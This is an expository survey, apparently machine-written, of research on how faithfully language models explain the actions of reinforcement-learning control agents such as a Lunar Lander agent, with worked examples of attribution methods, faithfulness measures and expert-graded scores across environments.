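# How faithfully language models explain the actions of control agents as environments grow more complex

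## Agents, environments and what the language model is shown

A control agent is a program that steers something step by step towards a goal, such as a spacecraft in a simulator, a robot arm or a figure in a game. Many such agents learn by trial and error and store what they have learned in a neural network whose numbers people cannot interpret. Since about 2023, researchers have been asking large language models (programs trained to continue text, such as GPT-4) to explain in plain words why an agent did what it did. Suppose a simulated lunar lander is to the right of its pad and still well above it. It is drifting further right, sinking and leaning slightly, and the agent fires the left engine. If someone puts those facts into a prompt and asks a language model why the agent did this, the answer will probably read well, but it may not be faithful or complete. An explanation is faithful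 if it states what actually determined the action, and its completeness is how much of what determined the action it covers.

The lander's state is a list of eight numbers, such as (0.20, 0.60, 0.30, −0.40, −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0). The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the simulator's documentation page, gives their order: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, angle, angular velocity, and a flag for each leg that turns to 1 when the leg touches the ground. The pad is at (0, 0). The numbers are on different scales (the sixth must be multiplied by 2.5 to get radians per second), which can matter when a language model has to read them raw. The lander has four possible actions: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right engine.

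After every step, the environment returns a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The simulator's source file, *lunar_lander.py*, credited to Oleg Klimov, computes a score: minus 100 times the distance to the pad, minus 100 times the speed, minus 100 times the size of the tilt, plus 10 for each leg on the ground. The reward is the change in that score, minus 0.3 if the main engine fired or 0.03 if a side engine fired. Our lander's score is about −123. If the left engine brought the tilt from −0.10 to −0.08 and nothing else changed, the score would rise by 2 and the reward would be 1.97. A crash loses 100 points and a safe landing earns 100.

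The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) writes the policy as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and calls a run of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on) a trajectory. An episode is a complete run, from the start to the landing or crash. In reinforcement learning, the network starts with arbitrary weights and plays many episodes while a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more total reward more likely. The final weights can land the craft without anyone having written a rule for landing it.

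The studies trained their agents with different algorithms. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, used proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, and Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, used deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward of each available action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. People cannot understand either kind of agent by reading its network's weights. Kim and colleagues' networks have four layers of 512 units, with 262,144 weights between two of those layers alone.

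The same source file also contains a short landing routine written by a person. For our lander, the routine sets the target angle to the horizontal speed plus half the horizontal position, 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The correction is half the gap between target and actual angle, minus the angular velocity: 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The routine fires the left engine when the correction is above 0.05 and the main engine is not needed more urgently, and both conditions hold here. We can therefore say exactly why the engine fired, which was to tilt the craft back towards the pad. A trained network may fire the same engine in the same state without containing any such rule to explain why. For this reason, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used hand-written policies to produce the behaviour for one of its tests, so that reference explanations could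 be generated from the rules.

### What the explainer receives

The explainer, the language model that explains the agent's actions, works from text. Studies differ considerably in how much that text reveals.

Belouadah and colleagues print their Lunar Lander prompt in full. It opens with the goal and the sign conventions (a positive horizontal speed means movement to the right). It then lists mechanics: firing the left engine increases leftward movement, counteracts rightward movement, and counteracts negative tilt and negative angular velocity. Next it warns against the common mistake of thinking that the left engine corrects a positive tilt, and it ends with the state, the action, a feature attribution and a set of instructions. An explainer that correctly reports what the left engine does to a negative tilt may have copied this from the prompt. The harder part is to pick which of these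 true effects mattered in this state. Signed numbers describe tilt more clearly than "left" and "right", because the negative tilt that the left engine corrects is a lean to the right in the simulator's code but a "left tilt" in Belouadah and colleagues' grading examples.

A prompt can include a history of steps instead of a single state. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, gave the explainer the most recent H steps, each a triple of state, action and reward, along with a description of the task and, in some conditions, the equations of motion. A history shows what the agent tends to do, which a single state cannot, but it may not go back far enough to include the cause. A sample prompt from Suntharamoorthy and colleagues, who asked language models to explain failures, contains the last 50 steps before a lander crashes.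 The simulator runs 50 steps per second, so this covers only the final second of the flight. The lander is already leaning at 0.51 radians (about 29 degrees) in the first of these steps, so whatever first tipped it over happened earlier.

A feature attribution is a list of numbers estimating how much each part of the state contributed to the chosen action. Belouadah and colleagues computed theirs with Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. One chooses a baseline state b, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line from b to the actual state x. At each point on the way one measures how sharply the network's score F for the chosen action responds to a small change in input i. The credit for that input is its distance from the baseline times the average response:

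creditᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

In a toy example, the score F for "fire left engine" depends only on horizontal speed v and tilt θ, with F = v − 4vθ. With v = 0.30, θ = −0.10 and a baseline of zero, F is 0.42. F changes with v at a rate of 1 − 4θ, which averages 1.2 along the line from the baseline to the state, so the credit for speed is 0.30 × 1.2 = 0.36. F changes with θ at a rate of −4v, which averages −0.6, so the credit for tilt is −0.10 × −0.6 = 0.06. The credits add up to 0.42, the full difference between F at the state and F at the baseline. The method splits the joint contribution of speed and tilt, 0.12, evenly between them.

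The choice of baseline matters because an input that equals its baseline value always gets zero credit. With a baseline of zeros, the horizontal position of a lander hovering exactly above the pad would get no credit, even if the agent left the side engines off because the lander was centred. Belouadah and colleagues name the algorithm but give no baseline.

Another option is a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model that imitates the policy. Zhang and colleagues used a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. They trained it in rounds, both on states the agent visited and on states the tree visited when it was in control. Without the second set, the tree would have no examples for situations it reached by departing from the agent's usual path. To describe a decision, they follow the tree's branches from the root to the action, turn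 the questions along the way into sentences and put them into the prompt. Their example is an engineer in a search-and-rescue game. One policy clears rubble as soon as it finds any and another explores every room first, but in the given state both send the engineer east. An explainer given only the state and the action could not tell which policy was in use. The decision paths do distinguish them, because the first tree's path consists of checks for rubble and the second's of checks for unexplored rooms.

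Kim and colleagues give every explainer a written description of the state, the chosen action and the relative estimates for the top few actions, so it can at least tell whether the agent's preference was slight or clear. Some of their explainers can also query the agent. A prompt-only explanation, by contrast, is one the language model writes from the prompt alone, with no further training, search or queries to the agent.

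Language models are usually prompted to reason step by step before they answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. A model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, based on everything before it, so its conclusion can draw on the intermediate steps. Lu and colleagues ask for compact reasoning, then a prediction, then the answer in a fixed format. Belouadah and colleagues tell the model to work out where the lander is relative to the pad, which way it tilts and turns, and how the action affects its position, speed and angle, and then to check its draft against the mechanics and the attribution. The resulting chain of thought is the language model's reasoning about the agent. The lander's network turned eight numbers into a choice of engine without producing a sentence, so it has no verbal reasoning for the language model to recover.

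### The environments

The episode lengths below for MountainCar, Pendulum, Acrobot, Lunar Lander and the robot arm come from the recordings Lu and colleagues collected. The Farama Foundation caps a Lunar Lander episode at 1,000 steps.

| Environment | Observation | Actions | From cause to effect | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 4 numbers | 2: push left or right | Short; a push alters the pole's swing at once | Belouadah and colleagues |
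| MountainCar: drive a weak car out of a valley | 2 numbers | 3: accelerate left, right or not at all | Long; the car has to build up momentum, about 100 steps | Lu and colleagues |
| Pendulum: swing a rod upright | 3 numbers | 1 continuous torque | Medium; about 50 steps | Lu and colleagues |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-link chain | 6 numbers | 3 torques at the joint | Long; about 100 steps | Lu and colleagues |
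| Frozen Lake: cross ice with holes in it | Position on an 8×8 grid (4×4 in a sample prompt) | 4 moves, with a chance of slipping sideways | Immediate; one move ends in a hole | Suntharamoorthy and colleagues |
| Lunar Lander | 8 numbers | 4: three engines or nothing | Long; about 250 steps | Belouadah, Lu, Suntharamoorthy and colleagues |
| Fetch robot arm: push, slide or lift an object | 25 numbers | 4 continuous values | 10 to 25 steps; in the sliding task the puck travels on out of reach | Lu and colleagues |
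| Search-and-rescue gridworld | Part of a grid with rooms, rubble and victims | Discrete moves; the engineer also clears rubble, the medic treats victims | Long; the medic may have to wait for the engineer | Zhang and colleagues |
| Crafter: gather, build and survive in an open world | 9×7 local map, inventory and other readings; 104 named features | Discrete: moving, making tools, sleeping, attacking and others | Very long; a tool made now may serve a goal much later | Kim and colleagues |

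No single column ranks the environments from easy to hard. MountainCar has an observation of only two numbers but one of the least obvious policies. At each step the engine adds or subtracts 0.001 of speed, while gravity can take away up to 0.0025, so the engine is weaker than gravity on the steep part of the hill. The car has to roll back up the opposite slope to gather speed, and an explainer has to recognize that the agent is accelerating away from the flag in order to reach it. The robot arm has an observation of 25 numbers and continuous controls, but it can finish in ten steps.

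### What "more complex" can mean

An explanation has more possible reasons to name when the state has more variables. Four variables give 15 possible sets of reasons, and eight give 255. The figure of 255 somewhat overstates the difficulty, since the lander's two leg flags stay at zero for most of the flight, but Crafter's 104 features have too many combinations for anyone to go through.

The more actions an agent can choose from, the more an explanation has to cover. In CartPole, explaining why the agent pushed left only means explaining why it didn't push right. In Lunar Lander, the explainer has to rule out three alternatives, and with continuous actions it has to explain why the agent applied a particular torque and not slightly less. The chance of guessing the action correctly also falls, from one in two in CartPole to one in three in MountainCar and one in four in Lunar Lander. Part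 of any drop in prediction scores between these tasks would therefore occur even if the language model understood them all equally well.

With delay, as in the car example, the reason for an action lies at another time, and with hidden information it lies outside what the agent can see. In the standard definitions, given by Suntharamoorthy and colleagues, a fully observable decision process consists of states, actions, a transition function (what state follows from a given state and action) and a reward function. A partially observable process also has a set of observations, the parts of the state that reach the agent. An explainer that gets the whole map of a rescue site could then cite rubble that the engineer could not detect. Crafter's policies also see only part of the state, because they act on a local map, and one of Kim and colleagues' test questions asks whether the agent would change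 its plan if it knew where a diamond was. A second agent makes explanation harder still, because an engineer's move may depend on what the medic is doing.

Unlike the other changes, giving an agent an unusual goal leaves the environment as it was. Kim and colleagues trained three Crafter policies with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one loses reward for attacking monsters. In the rescue game of Zhang and colleagues, one type of agent walks a fixed route and ignores rubble and victims. These agents don't behave like ordinary players, so common sense about games is a poor guide to their actions. A language model that knows Crafter well could give a reason that sounds sensible but doesn't fit the agent's goal.

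The studies mostly change several of these things at once. From CartPole to Lunar Lander, the observation grows from four numbers to eight, the number of actions grows from two to four, and the consequences of an action take longer to show. From MountainCar to the robot arm, the observation grows from two numbers to 25, the actions change from three discrete choices to four continuous values, and the episodes get shorter. The question also changes between Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander. In the sample prompts, the explainer has to account for one fatal move in Frozen Lake and a gradual failure over 50 steps in Lunar Lander. If explanations get worse from one environment to the next, we can't tell from the comparison alone which change caused it. Comparisons of the Crafter policies and of the two rescuers come closest to varying one thing, because the world stays fixed and only the agent's priorities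 differ.

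## What a faithful and complete explanation would have to do

Suppose a language model says that our lander's agent fired the left engine because the craft was leaning right and drifting away from the pad. In the simulator, the left engine does counteract such a lean, and most readers would accept the explanation. But the network might fire the left engine at this position and speed regardless of tilt. The explanation would then give a good reason for firing the engine, even though the lean played no part in the network's choice.

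In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warn against treating one as evidence of the other. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's belief has legal consequences.

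Being correct about the environment is also different from being faithful to the agent. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) describes a CartPole agent that pushes left near the left edge of the screen, even though moving further left will end the episode. The agent's predictions indicate that it pushes left to keep the pole upright and never learned that the edge matters, presumably because it rarely got there in training. A faithful explanation has to give this reason, even though it is a poor one. A soundness score, which grades an explanation from 0 to 2 on whether it is right about the mechanics and the goal, cannot show whether the explanation does this.

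Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and won't match the model's behavior for some inputs. Since critics can nearly always find such an input, they propose degrees of faithfulness, which may vary between models and tasks or between regions of the input space. An explainer could then be faithful enough in CartPole but not in Crafter, or while a lander is in mid-air but not while it is touching down.

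In practice, researchers compare explanations with something they can observe: a feature attribution, a person's account of the action, or the agent's behaviour in other states.

### Agreement with a feature attribution

The fidelity score, also graded from 0 to 2, is higher when an explanation names the features that an attribution ranks highest. Belouadah and colleagues also put the attribution into the prompt, so the score partly measures how well the explainer repeats what it was given. A more serious problem arises if the attribution itself is misleading about the policy.

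Integrated Gradients can give an input the same credit in two networks that respond to a change in that input in opposite ways. Suppose the score F for "fire left engine" depends only on horizontal speed v, with a baseline speed of 0 and a current speed of 0.30. With a single input, the method gives speed a credit of F(0.30) − F(0), regardless of the score at any other speed. In one network, F equals v. In another, F rises from 0 to 0.6 at a speed of 0.20, then falls by 0.03 for every further 0.01 of speed, reaching 0.30 at the current speed. Speed gets a credit of 0.30 in both. If the lander drifted at 0.32 instead, the first score would rise to 0.32 and the second would drop to 0.24. An explainer that concluded from this credit that faster drift would have raised the score would be right about the first network and wrong about the second.

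*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. It covers any method whose credits add up to the difference in output from the baseline, and which treats inputs separately when they do not interact. (The paper calls the first property "completeness", which is unrelated to the completeness of an explanation.) Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another common method, meet both conditions. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at telling whether the output rises or falls with a feature, or whether it responds to the feature at all. The theorem concerns the worst case over all such models, and for a linear model the attributions are right. However, the paper also reports failures on average, both over a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments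 on eight standard datasets.

Saliency maps for game-playing agents are a more concrete example. They attribute an agent's actions to pixels on the screen. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied an agent that plays Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to navigate. They altered the score by freezing it, counting it down from 3,000, resetting it at intervals or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the score's saliency followed nearly the same pattern over time. The correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward were between 0.04 and 0.27. The map was a reasonable source of hypotheses about the agent, but it could not be used to tell which were true. Atrey and colleagues also collected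 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three.

### Agreement with a person's account

Some earlier work on explaining game agents openly aimed for plausibility. *Rationalization* (2017) defined its goal as explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) trained a network on the remarks of people who thought aloud while playing Frogger. Rationales that match these remarks sound like a player's, but the paper acknowledged that the network's rationales do not necessarily reveal how the agent decides.

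Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The correct answer to the task should not be the standard either, because a method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. People also tend to assume that an agent is acting sensibly, so they would mark down a faithful account of the CartPole agent's behaviour at the edge of the screen.

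In Zhang and colleagues' study of search-and-rescue agents, for example, a domain expert wrote sample explanations for the prompts without knowing which policy had produced each move. The appendix labels one sample as an example of the search policy. In it, three rooms are still unexplored, one explored room contains rubble, and the engineer goes north. The expert explains that the engineer is probably heading for the closest rubble. But the search policy explores every room before clearing any rubble, so if the label is right, the expert's explanation is wrong.

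Even accurate human explanations of the same decision can differ. One pilot might mention the lander's drift and another its lean. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that comparing an explanation with a single human reference ignores other valid explanations. These objections have less force when the reference explanation comes from the rules of a hand-written policy.

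### Predicting the agent

Simulatability is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict what the agent will do in other states. This differs from how much the explanation helps readers with their own tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights would contain nothing true about how the model works. Predicting the agent's actions is a harder test because the agent may not do what the reader expects.

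A reader may still predict well without learning anything from the explanation. Someone who knows how landers work can guess the engine in many states. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) deals with this by collecting predictions before and after people see the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the difference between the two accuracies, which they call simulatability gain, and divide it by the most it could have been:

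normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader predicts 80% of the lander's actions without an explanation and 85% with one, the gain is 5 percentage points and the normalised gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. Mayne and colleagues applied this correction to 18 language models that explained their own answers to two-way questions, and found that the explanations added between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Reporting only the accuracy with explanations would have attributed to them much that the predictors could work out on their own.

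A correct prediction may also rest on the wrong reason. Given a sample of moves by Zhang and colleagues' fixed-route agent, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly 65% of the time according to the paper's table, or 60% according to its text, but never identified why the agent moved. Its predictions relied on the agent's north-south pattern and the fact that an agent in the top row cannot go further north. To expose a false reason behind correct predictions, a test would need states in which the pattern and the false reason lead to different actions.

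A wrong prediction is also ambiguous, because an explanation can be faithful but leave out something the reader needs. Mayne and colleagues recall a model that compares weights to decide that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To predict the model's answer on whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader must also know what weight it would give for a dollar bill. Similarly, "the agent fires the main engine when it is falling too fast" may be faithful, but the reader still has to guess what speed counts as too fast.

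### Precision, generality and completeness

Many earlier tests asked readers to predict the decision being explained, which the explanation could simply give away. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) instead asks readers to predict the model's answers to other inputs, called counterfactuals. In one example, GPT-4 answers "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explains that people in Muslim countries do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but it answers "no" to that question. The explanation is factually correct but gives the reader a false idea of the model.

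In their procedure, a language model writes several counterfactuals for each explanation. A person, or in some experiments GPT-4, then decides whether the explanation implies an answer to each one, using common sense only where the explanation is silent. If it implies nothing, the counterfactual drops out. The same definitions work for an agent. Let C* be the set of test states for which the explanation e implies an action, hₑ(s′) the action it implies in state s′, and π(s′) the action the agent actually takes. Then

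precision = the share of states s′ in C* for which hₑ(s′) = π(s′)

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two states in C*

Precision is about whether the implied predictions hold, and generality is about how varied the situations are in which the explanation implies anything.

Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. To check the measure, they made each model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. People's ratings of plausibility were almost uncorrelated with precision (0.012, compared with 0.388 between raters). Generality and precision were also practically uncorrelated. These language models were explaining their own answers, so the percentages don't carry over to control agents, but there is no obvious reason to expect plausibility to be a better guide when one system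 explains another.

Chen and colleagues suggest that precision depends on how complex the model's decision process is, not on how difficult the task is. The models answered 75.9% of the factual questions correctly and 66.7% of the questions about which of two replies people prefer, yet precision was higher on the second set (89.0%, against 79.8%). The comparison is imperfect because people made the predictions for the first set and GPT-4 made them for the second. If the suggestion is right, an agent that plays a hard game by a simple rule could be easy to explain.

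Measuring precision alone favors explanations that imply few predictions. Suppose we test two explanations on ten edited versions of our lander's state. A narrow one ("it fires the left engine when it is right of the pad, drifting right and leaning right") implies an action in two of them, and both predictions are correct. A broader one ("it fires the left engine when it is drifting right") implies an action in eight, and six are correct. The narrow explanation has a precision of 1.00 and the broad one 0.75, although the broad one gives the reader three times as many correct predictions. If the reader must predict all ten, and guesses at random among the four actions when the explanation doesn't imply one, the narrow explanation yields 2 + 8 × 0.25 = 4 correct predictions on average and the broad one 6 + 2 × 0.25 = 6.5. Mayne and colleagues' method likewise requires predictors to answer every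 question in a set chosen independently of the explanation.

Kim and colleagues say that the faithfulness score in their Crafter tests corresponds to precision, and that an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests. They therefore also report an informativeness score. A language model assigns this score by judging how much decision-relevant content an explanation contains, so the score does not show whether the extra content is true of the policy.

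A general explanation can also be incomplete. One that mentions only drift may apply to very different states and still omit the tilt. One way to estimate completeness is to erase inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such measures: how much the output changes without the features that the explanation ranks highest, and how closely those features alone reproduce the original output.

The earlier toy score, F = v − 4vθ, was 0.42 at a speed of 0.30 and a tilt of −0.10. If we keep the speed and set the tilt to zero, F is 0.30, so an explanation that names only speed accounts for 71% of the score and misses 29%. If we keep the tilt and set the speed to zero, F is zero. Integrated Gradients, however, attributed only 0.06 of the 0.42, or 14%, to the tilt. The 29% and 14% figures differ because speed and tilt act jointly. Jacovi and Goldberg note that methods of this kind assume that each part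 of the input contributes independently. A single percentage for completeness becomes less meaningful as variables interact more.

### When two policies choose the same action

Apart from the question of how to grade explanations, there is an argument that what an explainer can get right is limited. For example, an explainer might have to say whether the engineer is following the search policy or the rescue policy when it moves east under both.

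As an illustration, let the two policies be equally likely beforehand. Each sends the engineer east with probability 1, so by Bayes' rule

P(search | east) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

An explainer that names one strategy will be right half the time on average, however it chooses. Chain-of-thought prompting or a larger language model won't help, because the explainer still has to reason from the same state and action, which would have been the same under the other policy.

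Now add the engineer's earlier moves, and suppose that they had a probability of 0.9 under the search policy and 0.1 under the rescue policy:

P(search | east, earlier moves) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A second, independent stretch of moves with the same probabilities would raise this to 81/82, or about 0.99. But if both policies would have made the same moves throughout the history, the probability stays at 0.5, however long the history is. For example, if an engineer has not yet come across any rubble, its past moves don't show how it would deal with rubble.

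Policies may rarely be equally likely, and a language model may know which kind is more common. If 80% of engineers were rescuers, an explainer that always answered "rescue" would be right 80% of the time but wrong about every searcher, and people often most need explanations of unusual agents. GPT-4 behaved somewhat like this in Zhang and colleagues' ambiguous states. Given only the state and action, it named the strategy correctly in 70% of the 20 rescue cases and none of the 20 search cases. The sample explanations in the prompt may have contributed, since an expert had described a searching engineer as looking for rubble.

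More surprisingly, GPT-4 also scored 0% on the search cases when the prompt included a sample of the agent's states and actions. Either those samples didn't separate the two policies or GPT-4 failed to use them. The argument from Bayes' rule limits how well an explainer can do, but an explainer can fall well short of that limit. Better reasoning may reduce this shortfall by extracting more from a history that contains the answer. With the surrogate tree's decision path in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 90% on both kinds of case.

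A feature attribution can also raise the ceiling, because it is computed from the agent's network and so may differ between two agents that take the same action. An attribution would presumably give more credit to unexplored rooms for a searching engineer and to rubble for a rescuer. This helps only to the extent that the attributions differ, and Bilodeau and colleagues showed that models with the same attribution can behave in arbitrarily different ways.

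Queries to the policy are more reliable. Someone could put rubble in the engineer's room while other rooms are still unexplored and run the policy. The rescue policy clears the rubble and the search policy moves on, so a single query distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating a model many times once the question is clear. Herrewijnen and colleagues caution that language models can give different outputs for the same input and may react to a missing comma, which makes such tests hard to interpret. A deep Q-network that always takes the action with the highest estimate doesn't have the first problem. In an environment as large as Crafter, it is difficult to choose which queries to run.

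Greater complexity can lower or raise the ceiling on an explainer's accuracy. If a diamond seeker, an item hoarder and a pacifist would all chop the same tree, and each is equally likely, an explainer that sees only the state and action can identify the agent's goal no more than one time in three. But a richer set of actions can reveal more about the agent. An exact torque, for example, would distinguish many policies that all push left.

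Without further information, an explainer can still say that the move fits both strategies. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) reports that people who saw only a few actions recognised the ambiguity and offered a range of distinct explanations. Such an answer would be honest about the engineer, but it would not tell the reader which strategy was behind the move.

Some ambiguity remains however much behaviour one observes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann on inferring what people want from what they do, which shows that even a preference for simpler models cannot rule out absurd accounts that fit the behaviour equally well, such as that people act to frustrate their own preferences. One can describe the lander's policy as maximising the reward or as minimising its negative, and both descriptions predict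 the same action in every state. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much work on faithfulness assumes that two models share a reasoning process if and only if they make the same predictions. On that assumption, the difference between the descriptions doesn't matter. Anyone who rejects that assumption would have to look for evidence inside the network.

This affects which explanations researchers can test. One run of the policy on an edited state could refute the claim "With less drift, the agent would not have fired the left engine." Atrey and colleagues quote a claim from the literature that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and they see no way to falsify it.

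## Explanations graded by experts in CartPole and Lunar Lander

The most direct test of whether explanations get worse in a harder environment is a study by Belouadah and colleagues, published in a peer-reviewed journal in November 2025. They trained one agent to balance the pole in CartPole and another to land the craft in Lunar Lander, both with proximal policy optimisation. They took 15 states they considered representative from each environment and asked seven language models why the agent had acted as it did. Each model explained each state three times, giving 45 explanations per model and environment, and experts graded the results. The study also tried search and extra training, but the scores below are for chain-of-thought prompting alone, with one answer per prompt.

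Two of the seven, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, are reasoning models, trained to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B are large general-purpose models, and the other two are smaller versions of LLaMA 3.1 with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. All seven came out between May 2024 and January 2025. The prompts already contained the mechanics and the feature attribution, so they gave the models nearly everything the experts would check.

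### How the experts graded

| Grade | Soundness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Describes correctly how the action affects the state and connects this to the agent's goal, without errors | Clearly links all the top features in the attribution to the decision |
| 1 | Contradicts nothing, but is vague, incomplete or weakly connected to the goal | Mentions some top features but omits others or treats them vaguely |
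| 0 | Gets a fact wrong or contradicts the agent's goal | Omits all top features, cites irrelevant ones, or has a soundness of 0 |

Suppose the attribution for our lander gives the tilt a credit of 0.30, the angular velocity 0.20, the horizontal speed 0.08 and everything else less than 0.05. An explainer writes: "The agent fired the left engine to counteract the negative tilt, which keeps the craft steady enough to land safely." This scores 2 for soundness because the tilt is negative (−0.10), the left engine counteracts a negative tilt according to the prompt's mechanics, and the sentence connects that effect to landing. For fidelity, we compare the explanation with the attribution, where tilt and angular velocity have the most credit. The explanation names only the tilt, so it scores 1. It would have scored 2 if it had said "the negative tilt and the negative angular velocity".

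If the longer version said "positive tilt" instead of "negative tilt", it would still name both top features, but it would misread the state and make the mistake that the prompt warns about. Soundness would drop to 0, and fidelity would drop to 0 as a result. If the explainer had instead written that the left engine counteracts the positive horizontal speed and so brings the craft back to the pad, soundness would be 2 because the explanation is true and serves the goal, but fidelity would be 0 because speed is not among the top two features. A separate fidelity score is most useful in cases like this, where the explanation gives a good reason for the action that was not the agent's reason.

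The rubric does not specify how many features count as "top". Elsewhere in the study, Belouadah and colleagues prompt an automatic evaluator for the two features with the largest positive credit, and their worked examples for the experts also use two.

### The scores

| Language model | Soundness, CartPole | Soundness, Lunar Lander | Fidelity, CartPole | Fidelity, Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
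| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.81 | 1.51 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 1.75 | 1.39 | 1.72 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 1.78 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 1.02 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 1.42 | 0.72 | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.48 |

Every model except o1-preview did worse in Lunar Lander than in CartPole. The three large general-purpose models scored between 1.75 and 1.81 in CartPole, but between 1.05 and 1.51 in Lunar Lander. Testing them only in CartPole would have given no reason to expect GPT-4o to do so much worse than Claude in Lunar Lander.

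An average of 1.00 could mean that every explanation was vague, or that half were perfect and half were false. Belouadah and colleagues therefore also compare the share of unsound explanations, those with a soundness of 0:

Δunsound = (unsound / all explanations, Lunar Lander) − (unsound / all explanations, CartPole)

In the paper's example, the unsound share rises from 10% in CartPole to 30% in Lunar Lander, so Δunsound is 0.2. The share triples, rising by 20 percentage points, though the paper calls this a 20% increase. The measured increase was 33 percentage points for GPT-4o, 48 for LLaMA 70B and 42 for LLaMA 8B. It was zero for o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, so DeepSeek R1's slightly lower average in Lunar Lander must come from a few explanations graded 1.

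We can partly reconstruct the shares behind these differences. The highest grade is 2, so if a model's average is m, the share of its explanations graded 0 is at most 1 − m/2. Belouadah and colleagues report error rates of 27% to 42% for the large general-purpose models in Lunar Lander. Only GPT-4o's average is low enough for 42%, so about 42% of its explanations were unsound in Lunar Lander and about 9% in CartPole. (Claude's average of 1.51 allows at most 24.5%, so even 27% is too high for Claude.) For LLaMA 70B they report an error rate above 63%, and its average of 0.72 allows at most 64%. Its explanations of the lander were therefore seldom vague, and nearly all of the roughly one third that were not wrong must have earned the full 2.

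These figures come from few states. Three explanations of the same state are probably not independent, because a model that misreads a tilt once is likely to misread it again. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's increase of 33 points runs from about 4 to 62 if the repeats add no information, and from about 16 to 50 if they are fully independent. The direction of the change is fairly reliable, since all five models without special training in reasoning got worse, but they all explained the same states, so an unlucky choice of states would have hurt them all. Even a model with a perfect score on 15 states could be wrong in up to 18% of all states, at 95% confidence.

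There may have been even fewer states. An average of 45 whole-number grades can be 1.80 or 1.82, but not 1.81 or 0.72. Thirteen of the fourteen soundness averages in the table fit 33 grades, or 11 states in three runs, if the extra decimals were cut off instead of rounded. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It also doesn't report how many experts graded the explanations or how often they agreed, though it acknowledges that human graders had difficulty with ambiguous and partly correct explanations.

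### What a high fidelity score means

Soundness and fidelity are identical to two decimals in 10 of the 14 pairs in the table and differ by 0.03 in three more. The only clear gap is for LLaMA 8B in CartPole, where fidelity is higher. That can happen when an explanation names the right features but is vague about how the action affects them.

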